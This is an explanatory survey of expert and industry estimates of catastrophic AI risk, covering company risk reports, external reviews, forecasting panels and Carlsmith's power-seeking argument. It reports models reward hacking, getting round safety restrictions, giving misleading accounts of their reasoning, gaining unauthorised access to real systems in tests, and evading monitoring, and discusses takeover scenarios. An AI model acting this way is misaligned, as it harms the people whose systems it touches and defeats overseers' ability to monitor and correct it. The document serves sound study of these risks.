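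Most employees of these companies did not sign, but the number who declined is unknown because the statement does not record how many people had the chance to sign. Dividing 1,171 by the companies' total workforce would give a meaningless rate, because Google and Meta employ huge numbers of people who do not work on frontier AI. Those who did not sign may have never seen the statement, disagreed with it, avoided petitions in general or wanted something stronger. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued for something stronger in September. He said that the companies' version of pacing the frontier amounted to "don't speed up a lot", and that people doing something so dangerous should simply slow down.

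The number of signatures also doesn't show how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign because they think preparing to slow down is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. The person at 50% could also refuse because they think the request is too mild.

The comments some signatories added show this variety. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted AI introduced deliberately, with assurances about safety, governance and the public interest. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that the industry might need ways to coordinate.

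The statement is therefore good evidence that more than a thousand insiders take seriously the possibility that AI will advance faster than humans can control it. It is stronger evidence than the September posts because the signatories include the scientific leaders of several rival companies. It doesn't confirm Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone within a few years, since it mentions neither extinction nor a date.

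### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

By November, the debate inside the companies had shifted to particular systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, these models had proved difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

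Mills's sources gave technical reasons for their concern. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. A more capable model is better at finding ways to collect the reward without doing the task as intended, including by getting round safety restrictions. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models write down less of their reasoning and sometimes give a misleading account of it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would make many current safety methods useless.

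An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

Anthropic's reply exposes a weakness in the option of reserving the strongest models for the companies' own use. Keeping a model inside the company would keep it away from most criminals who might misuse it, but if the main danger is that the model escapes control, the company's research computers may be among the worst places to run it.

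Mills's article shows what kind of concern exists, but "many employees" is her sources' impression of their colleagues, and two dozen people would be a tiny share of the staff even if all of them worked there. Their doubts also do not imply a particular p(doom), since an employee may oppose a release because of hacking or biological weapons while thinking extinction very unlikely.

### Anthropic's assessment of its current models

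Companies also assess the danger of the models they already have. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable was an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in these models was low.

The argument for this rating combines several claims:

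- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and has escaped detection is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour.
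- Hidden misalignment might instead appear only in certain situations, but the expected harm from it is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if a model had severe, undetected misalignment in all its behaviour. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent or the model being unable to act on it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that dangerous abilities or tendencies could appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it realises.

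Anthropic's risk ratings have risen over time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". An Anthropic assessment from around April 2026 still rated it very low, but higher than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's August report raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Because the ratings are words, it's hard to say how large these increases are.

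In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

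METR had much more access for its work on a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers.

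A low rating for the July models is compatible with a high estimate of long-run risk. Hubinger was one of the two internal reviewers of the October 2025 report. A month later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones.

A very low risk of extinction today can be consistent with Hubinger's estimate for the decade. If, for example, the risk is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year, it comes to about 10% over ten years, with roughly half of that in the last year.

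METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic makes this pattern more plausible. If the July models were safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous, each more capable model is less likely to be safe for that reason. The staff who spoke to Mills were describing the November models, after four more months of development, so their alarm is compatible with a low rating for July.

Experts disagree about how far ahead such a rating can hold. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over a period of months. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

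## What superforecasters, policy experts and safety researchers say

People inside frontier AI companies mostly share their views publicly as individuals. Outside the companies, researchers have asked whole groups the same questions about what will happen by specific dates, which makes the answers easier to compare. They have also tested whether people who disagree about the danger come closer to agreement after months of exchanging arguments.

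### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That test was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological threats, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change and 15 in long-run risks to humanity in general. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan was for the experts to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, and for discussion to bring the two groups to a shared estimate.

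Participants went through four stages between June and October. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so the two groups could argue with each other. In the fourth, each merged team read another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades, which made it hard to award prizes for accuracy. On distant questions, participants therefore also predicted other participants' answers, which the organisers could check immediately. This gives people a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it rewards them for knowing what others think, and the whole group could be wrong.

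The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For extinction through nuclear war by the same date, the median nuclear expert gave 0.55%, about seven times the median superforecaster's 0.074%. The gap in percentage points is much larger for AI (2.6 points against about half a point), but the similar ratios suggest that part of the gap over AI has little to do with AI itself. People who spend their careers on a danger may understand it better, or they may have chosen the career because they already found the danger alarming.

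Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Seven people put the probability of extinction through AI at exactly zero. Among the remaining AI experts and superforecasters, the 5th percentile estimate was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%.

### Why the groups did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's position. They find this puzzling if participants weighed evidence methodically and shared what they knew, because their views should then have moved closer together. They think it makes more sense if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by the outcome in their lifetime.

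Two findings fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where results would soon expose a mistake. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. But the first finding has another possible explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it passes some level of ability would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

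Some participants blamed the format, recalling that months had passed before superforecasters and experts exchanged views, and that many people had lost energy by then. The organisers required people to post during the first team stage but not later, and the exchange took place in written comment threads. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If many people hardly took part in the final argument, the result doesn't show that good arguments fail to persuade. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the Institute's 2023 follow-up study of concerned people and sceptics.

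The experts were also not a random sample of their fields. The organisers contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to find the most effective ways to do good and treats AI as a major danger, so the median of 3% may be higher than AI specialists in general would have given. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

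### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), recruited a broader group. It began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028, with new questions roughly every month. The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in policy organisations and think tanks. The Institute also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

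The first three waves gave little support to the common assumption that economists are sceptical about AI and industry staff are enthusiastic. The Institute compared every pair of expert groups on every question that measured the speed of progress, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. If the groups held identical views, chance alone would produce about 20.

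The industry result is weak evidence about frontier AI companies. Only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the comparison grouped them with the other industry panellists. With so few people, it could miss even a large difference between frontier staff and other experts. The questions also concerned abilities, adoption and social effects, so the answers don't show whether company staff worry more about extinction.

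Forecasts in the panel vary much more between individual experts than between professions, so knowing that a forecaster is an economist reveals little about the forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes 51% of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty.

### Rising expectations in Wave 8

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists assigned a probability to each level of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

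A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. The two groups converged more than in the tournament, although this time nobody paid them to persuade each other. A likely reason is that both had watched nine months of AI progress, evidence they could share more easily than arguments about 2100.

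Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Experts now give a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. These are not direct forecasts of danger, because a technology could reach Level 10 by curing most diseases or by killing everyone.

In Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panellists then assumed that this will happen and gave the year, with a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates don't account for the 20% chance, implied by the median forecasts, that it won't happen before 2100.

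The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Multiplying the 80% by each of the other two figures gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not some time between those years, probably in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

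The panel's AGI forecasts are also for when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which might be years after a system first meets the definition. Superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. They also thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. In the previous autumn's wave, superforecasters had usually expected slower progress than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), written by a member of the panel, compares the panel's forecasts with results and shows that it has tended to underestimate recent progress.

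### Vote shares reported as probabilities

LEAP's first report, from November 2025, wrongly presented a forecast of panellists' choices as the probability of a scenario. The Institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The report gave this as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely resemble rapid progress.

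A share of votes differs from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, two experts could both expect an average vote of 23% for the rapid scenario but disagree about how the panel will vote. One might be sure that progress will be uneven, so that exactly 23% of panellists will call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first expert sees no chance that most panellists will choose the rapid scenario, while the second sees a 23% chance.

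The second expert might also have answered 0%, since that is the most likely vote. The published average may combine answers from people who understood the question differently, and nobody can recover their probabilities from it.

Readers pointed out the problem on an online forum, and the blogger titotal described it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. By early December the Institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction removes one piece of evidence that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do. Other answers, including the AGI dates from Wave 8, still support that conclusion. Wave 8 avoided the same confusion by asking directly for the probability that a majority would agree.

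### Catastrophe and benefits in later waves

LEAP's Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered major risks. The median expert gave a higher chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity if progress is rapid, both by 2100 and by earlier deadlines.

| Deadline | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For the two later dates, rapid progress multiplies the risk by five. The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists both attributed this to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow so large. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

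The median expert also thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The published highlights of Waves 8, 9 and 10 contain no estimate for extinction, and the closest figure is for a catastrophe that most of humanity could survive.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, seems far more alarming than LEAP's forecasts. The experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years for 18 of the 24 risks. LEAP's median expert put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at no more than 1%, even with rapid AI progress.

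Much of this difference could come from the size of disaster people had in mind. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2050. If such a disaster happens, the forecast chance that it will happen by 2031 is one in four. Together these forecasts imply a chance of about 15% by 2031, much closer to MIT's figures.

Wave 10, in June and July, used the same scenarios for questions about benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill about 500,000 people in 2050 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. So the same people can expect rapid progress to bring both longer lives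 and a greater risk of mass death.

Even in the rapid scenario, these experts forecast a fairly familiar world. The median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 under that scenario, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually imagine much faster change. Someone who thinks AI could match the best humans at almost everything and yet leave growth at 5% may find it easier to believe that institutions could keep up.

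### AI safety leaders

The highest group estimate from 2026 comes from people who work on these dangers. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting, surveyed people due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

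The question didn't say that AI had to be the cause. One respondent thought full extinction was hard to bring about and was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought that permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility and that it might not make the future bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if humans deliberately handed power to successors who shared many of their values.

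An expert's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover can be much higher than their estimate of the chance of human extinction. In an online discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, the two figures imply about a 9% chance of extinction, though it could come long after the ten years because Greenblatt's estimate covers the three centuries after a takeover.

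The safety leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and none named a year after 2045. They defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs. LEAP's definition leaves out physical jobs but is stricter in another way, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the typical safety leader expects AGI at least 17 years earlier than the typical LEAP expert.

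Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). In a simple linear comparison, expected dates would account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement among these 59 people must therefore come from other beliefs or from different interpretations of the question.

Selection affects this survey more than any other here. People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to make a career of working on it, and even less likely to be invited to a summit about it. The lowest answer was 5%, which is the median answer among AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. Selection probably also makes the predicted AGI dates earlier, since people who expect AGI in 2100 have less reason to work on its dangers now.

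The respondents may not represent the safety field either. A safety researcher complained that the organisers had partly chosen guests who shared their outlook, and guessed that such people accounted for about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers accepted that the event drew on a particular community, but doubted that the reading material had influenced the answers much. The median of 25% is good evidence of what that community believes, but it is much too high as an estimate of expert opinion in general.

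### Foreign policy experts

A forecast of catastrophe also depends on what governments do, and policy specialists know more about governments than about neural networks. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expect of AI and its governance in 2035. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* gives no estimate of extinction risk, but the answers it reports are relevant to whether anyone would prevent extinction.

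More than 80% of respondents expect AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% think regulators, courts and other domestic institutions will keep pace with AI. Respondents consider an agreement between the United States and China the most likely way to get binding rules, although relations between them make one hard to reach. About 70% expect frontier AI companies to be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035.

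More than 70% also named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change. Some LEAP panellists similarly argued that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a tenth of humanity died. This argument holds only if the first serious accident is small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. Someone who expects a gradual series of accidents can therefore agree with the foreign policy experts about today's institutions and still think extinction unlikely, but warnings offer little reassurance to anyone who expects a sudden loss of control.

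The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is less pessimistic than the other survey, but the two do not contradict each other, because a single restriction is much easier to achieve than governance that keeps up with the technology.

### All the group estimates together

The table gives each group's median estimate. Sample sizes for the tournament and LEAP are the numbers at the start.

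| Group and sample | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks | 2008 | Superintelligent AI causes extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| 524 AI researchers (Zhang's survey) | 2019 | Extremely bad long-run effect of advanced AI | None | 2% |
| 738 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2022 | Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming HLMI | None | 5% |
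| 2,704 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming HLMI | None | 5% |
| 1,321 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
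| 89 superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 32 AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% |
| 89 superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| 32 AI experts (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| 11 AI sceptics (adversarial collaboration) | 2023 | AI causes existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
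| 11 people concerned about AI (adversarial collaboration) | 2023 | AI causes existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| 339 experts (LEAP) | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, assuming slow progress | 2100 | 2% |
| 339 experts (LEAP) | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, assuming rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

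The table omits the foreign policy experts because nobody asked them for such a probability, and the UCL researchers because they named worries instead of giving one. It also omits staff at frontier AI companies because their individual statements can't substitute for a group median.

The safest comparisons are between people who answered the same question in the same study. Readers can compare superforecasters with AI experts in the tournament, and sceptics with concerned people in the adversarial collaboration, although the Institute chose both groups in the collaboration because they disagreed. The 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts rows for HLMI are also comparable.

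LEAP's experts and the tournament's AI experts estimated the chance of the same number of deaths by the same year. An expert's overall estimate should normally lie between their estimates for slow and rapid progress, so LEAP's overall median is probably between 2% and 10%, compared with 12% in the tournament. These rows show no increase in experts' worry about this outcome between 2022 and 2026. But LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, while the tournament attracted people already interested in existential risk, and this difference could hide increased worry among individual AI experts.

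The question on which safety leaders gave 25% is worded most like the one on which AI researchers gave 5%, which asked about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The safety leaders' question covered a period about 25 years shorter, which should lower their figure, but it also allowed for causes other than AI, which should raise it. Neither figure is comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because both surveys counted permanent disempowerment and the tournament did not.

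## The chain of claims behind a risk estimate

A group median of 3% or 25% doesn't show how anyone arrived at their estimate. Joe Carlsmith is unusual in having published a probability for each step of his reasoning. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, in which people build AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, and then lose control of them. His much-cited 5% estimate is the product of the probabilities he gave to six claims.

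Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

### Six premises and their product

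Each probability in the table assumes that all the claims above it are true.

| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
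| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051. None of the six probabilities is below 40%, yet the result is about one in twenty. Doubling both 40% figures would quadruple the result to about 21%. If one person gives 60% to each of six steps and another gives 90%, they might seem to disagree only moderately when discussing any one step, but their final estimates are 5% and 53%.

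Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his numbers. Using low values for every step gave a result of about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the total, but his original figures suggest that it is easy to reach. If APS systems are certain to arrive and companies are certain to want them, the probabilities of the remaining four steps multiply to 9.9%. In November 2025 he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

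Carlsmith also tried a version with only three steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, put the same steps at 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall.

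Soares's estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 1.3 on whether the systems arrive, 2.7 on whether safe ones are much harder to build, and almost 5 on whether unsafe ones would cause a catastrophe. Most of their disagreement is therefore about what happens after the technology exists. Researchers have also measured which beliefs separate larger groups of optimists and pessimists.

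### Whether such systems arrive soon

Carlsmith's original estimate gives a 95% chance that this kind of catastrophe doesn't happen. Late arrival accounts for 35 of those percentage points, more than any other single factor. Soares gives a much smaller chance of avoiding catastrophe, and late arrival accounts for about two-thirds of that chance.

LeCun has long argued that language models can't reach human-level intelligence just by getting larger, because they learn from text and lack a good model of the physical world. He left Meta to build a different kind of system. But he expects machines to match humans eventually, so this argument implies only that any danger would come later. His near-zero risk estimate depends more on his view of what goals such machines would have.

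Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing a method, building a useful product with it, and getting organisations to adopt that product as separate steps, the last of which is slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take similarly long to transform the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Someone could accept this and still assign 100% probability to Carlsmith's first claim, which only requires that people can build the systems. The essay bears more on how soon anyone would trust AI with enough control to do a trillion dollars of damage.

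At the other extreme, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but might not. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the major powers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios in *First look* that a delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings.

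If he is right, the date of arrival affects every later step. Two people could agree on a 65% chance of APS systems by 2070 while one expects them in 2028 and the other in 2065. The first should usually be more worried about the remaining steps, because developers would have 37 fewer years to learn how to make such systems safe.

Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that incentives to build AI systems with planning and strategic awareness would be weak, mainly because companies might not need those abilities and could do most work with collections of narrow tools. Relying on narrow tools looks less likely now that companies sell AI agents that plan and act over many steps, although an agent can plan a software project without modelling power over people.

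### Whether they would pursue unintended aims

Carlsmith gave 40% to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build. To count as safe, a system only had to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually met. It didn't have to behave well in every conceivable situation, which he thought would be very difficult to achieve. Developers could help by limiting what the system can do, watching it and training hard against any power-seeking they see. But current training methods reward behaviour that developers can measure, and developers neither directly control nor understand the objectives behind it.

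Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely mainly on this last point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and that nobody chooses the resulting aims. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception and enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, an AI might behave as its developers want during training but pursue something strange once it has more options.

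Hinton's worry relies less on assumptions about strange aims, because he expects capable systems to try to stay switched on and gain control whatever their goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. In 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, because he doubted that people could keep a smarter system submissive.

LeCun replies that the urge to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence, and that engineers can build machines without it. This doesn't answer Hinton, whose argument requires only that a system have a goal that power would help it achieve. LeCun's proposed design is a better reply, because a system built that way could act only to achieve objectives people gave it and within limits they built in. But companies don't build today's leading models this way, so his reassurance would apply to those models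 only if developers could find an equally dependable way to set their objectives.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the argument from intermediate goals itself. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines mathematical results that supporters have used to argue that AI systems will tend to seek power, and finds them inadequate. Power can be useful for most goals without any particular system pursuing it, and a system that seeks some power, as a chess program seeks control of the centre of the board, might never seek enough to disempower humanity.

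Bengio accepts much of Hinton's concern. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to avoid the problem by developing what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. If such systems could do most of the work companies want from agents, Carlsmith's claim about incentives would be false. But somebody will probably build agents anyway if they are more profitable.

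Recent incidents provide some direct evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

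The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these cases are weak evidence of how often the released versions would misbehave. Anthropic also does not describe a model trying to gain lasting power. But the second fault is a small example of what Hinton describes, since the models did something nobody wanted because it helped with their assigned task. The incidents make it harder to argue that AI systems harm people only when someone tells them to. They do not show whether such behaviour would grow into a sustained effort to take control.

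### Whether people would notice failures and correct them

Carlsmith thought it plausible that the world would see a series of worsening failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and contain each of them. Companies would recall products, governments would pass laws, and a frightening enough accident could lead to international bans that seem impossible today. He pointed out that nuclear accidents had slowed the spread of nuclear power and that societies had refused to clone humans. He offered climate change as a counterexample, since decades of clear warnings have not produced an adequate response.

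Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident that problems with AI will be corrected. They argue that businesses rarely give a new system important work until it has proved reliable on lesser tasks, and that companies whose products cause accidents tend to lose out to competitors. They also recommend protections that don't depend on an AI being aligned, such as restricting its access, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. Organisations already use similar protections against untrustworthy staff and software.

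Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can learn from failures only if they survive them. They think the first system able to defeat humanity would have to be safe on the first attempt, and that tests on weaker systems could mislead because a weaker system has no chance of winning and so no reason to try. Carlsmith similarly argues that detection could be difficult because a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after release, until open power-seeking became worth the risk. The main question is whether the early, survivable failures will resemble the dangerous one closely enough to teach people how to prevent it.

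The Claude incidents fit both accounts. Anthropic disclosed them, changed its practices within a month and planned an independent review. But it acknowledged that it had described both faults in reports on earlier models, so noticing them hadn't been enough to fix them.

Correction also depends on people being able to tell what a model is doing. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that developers may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported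 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

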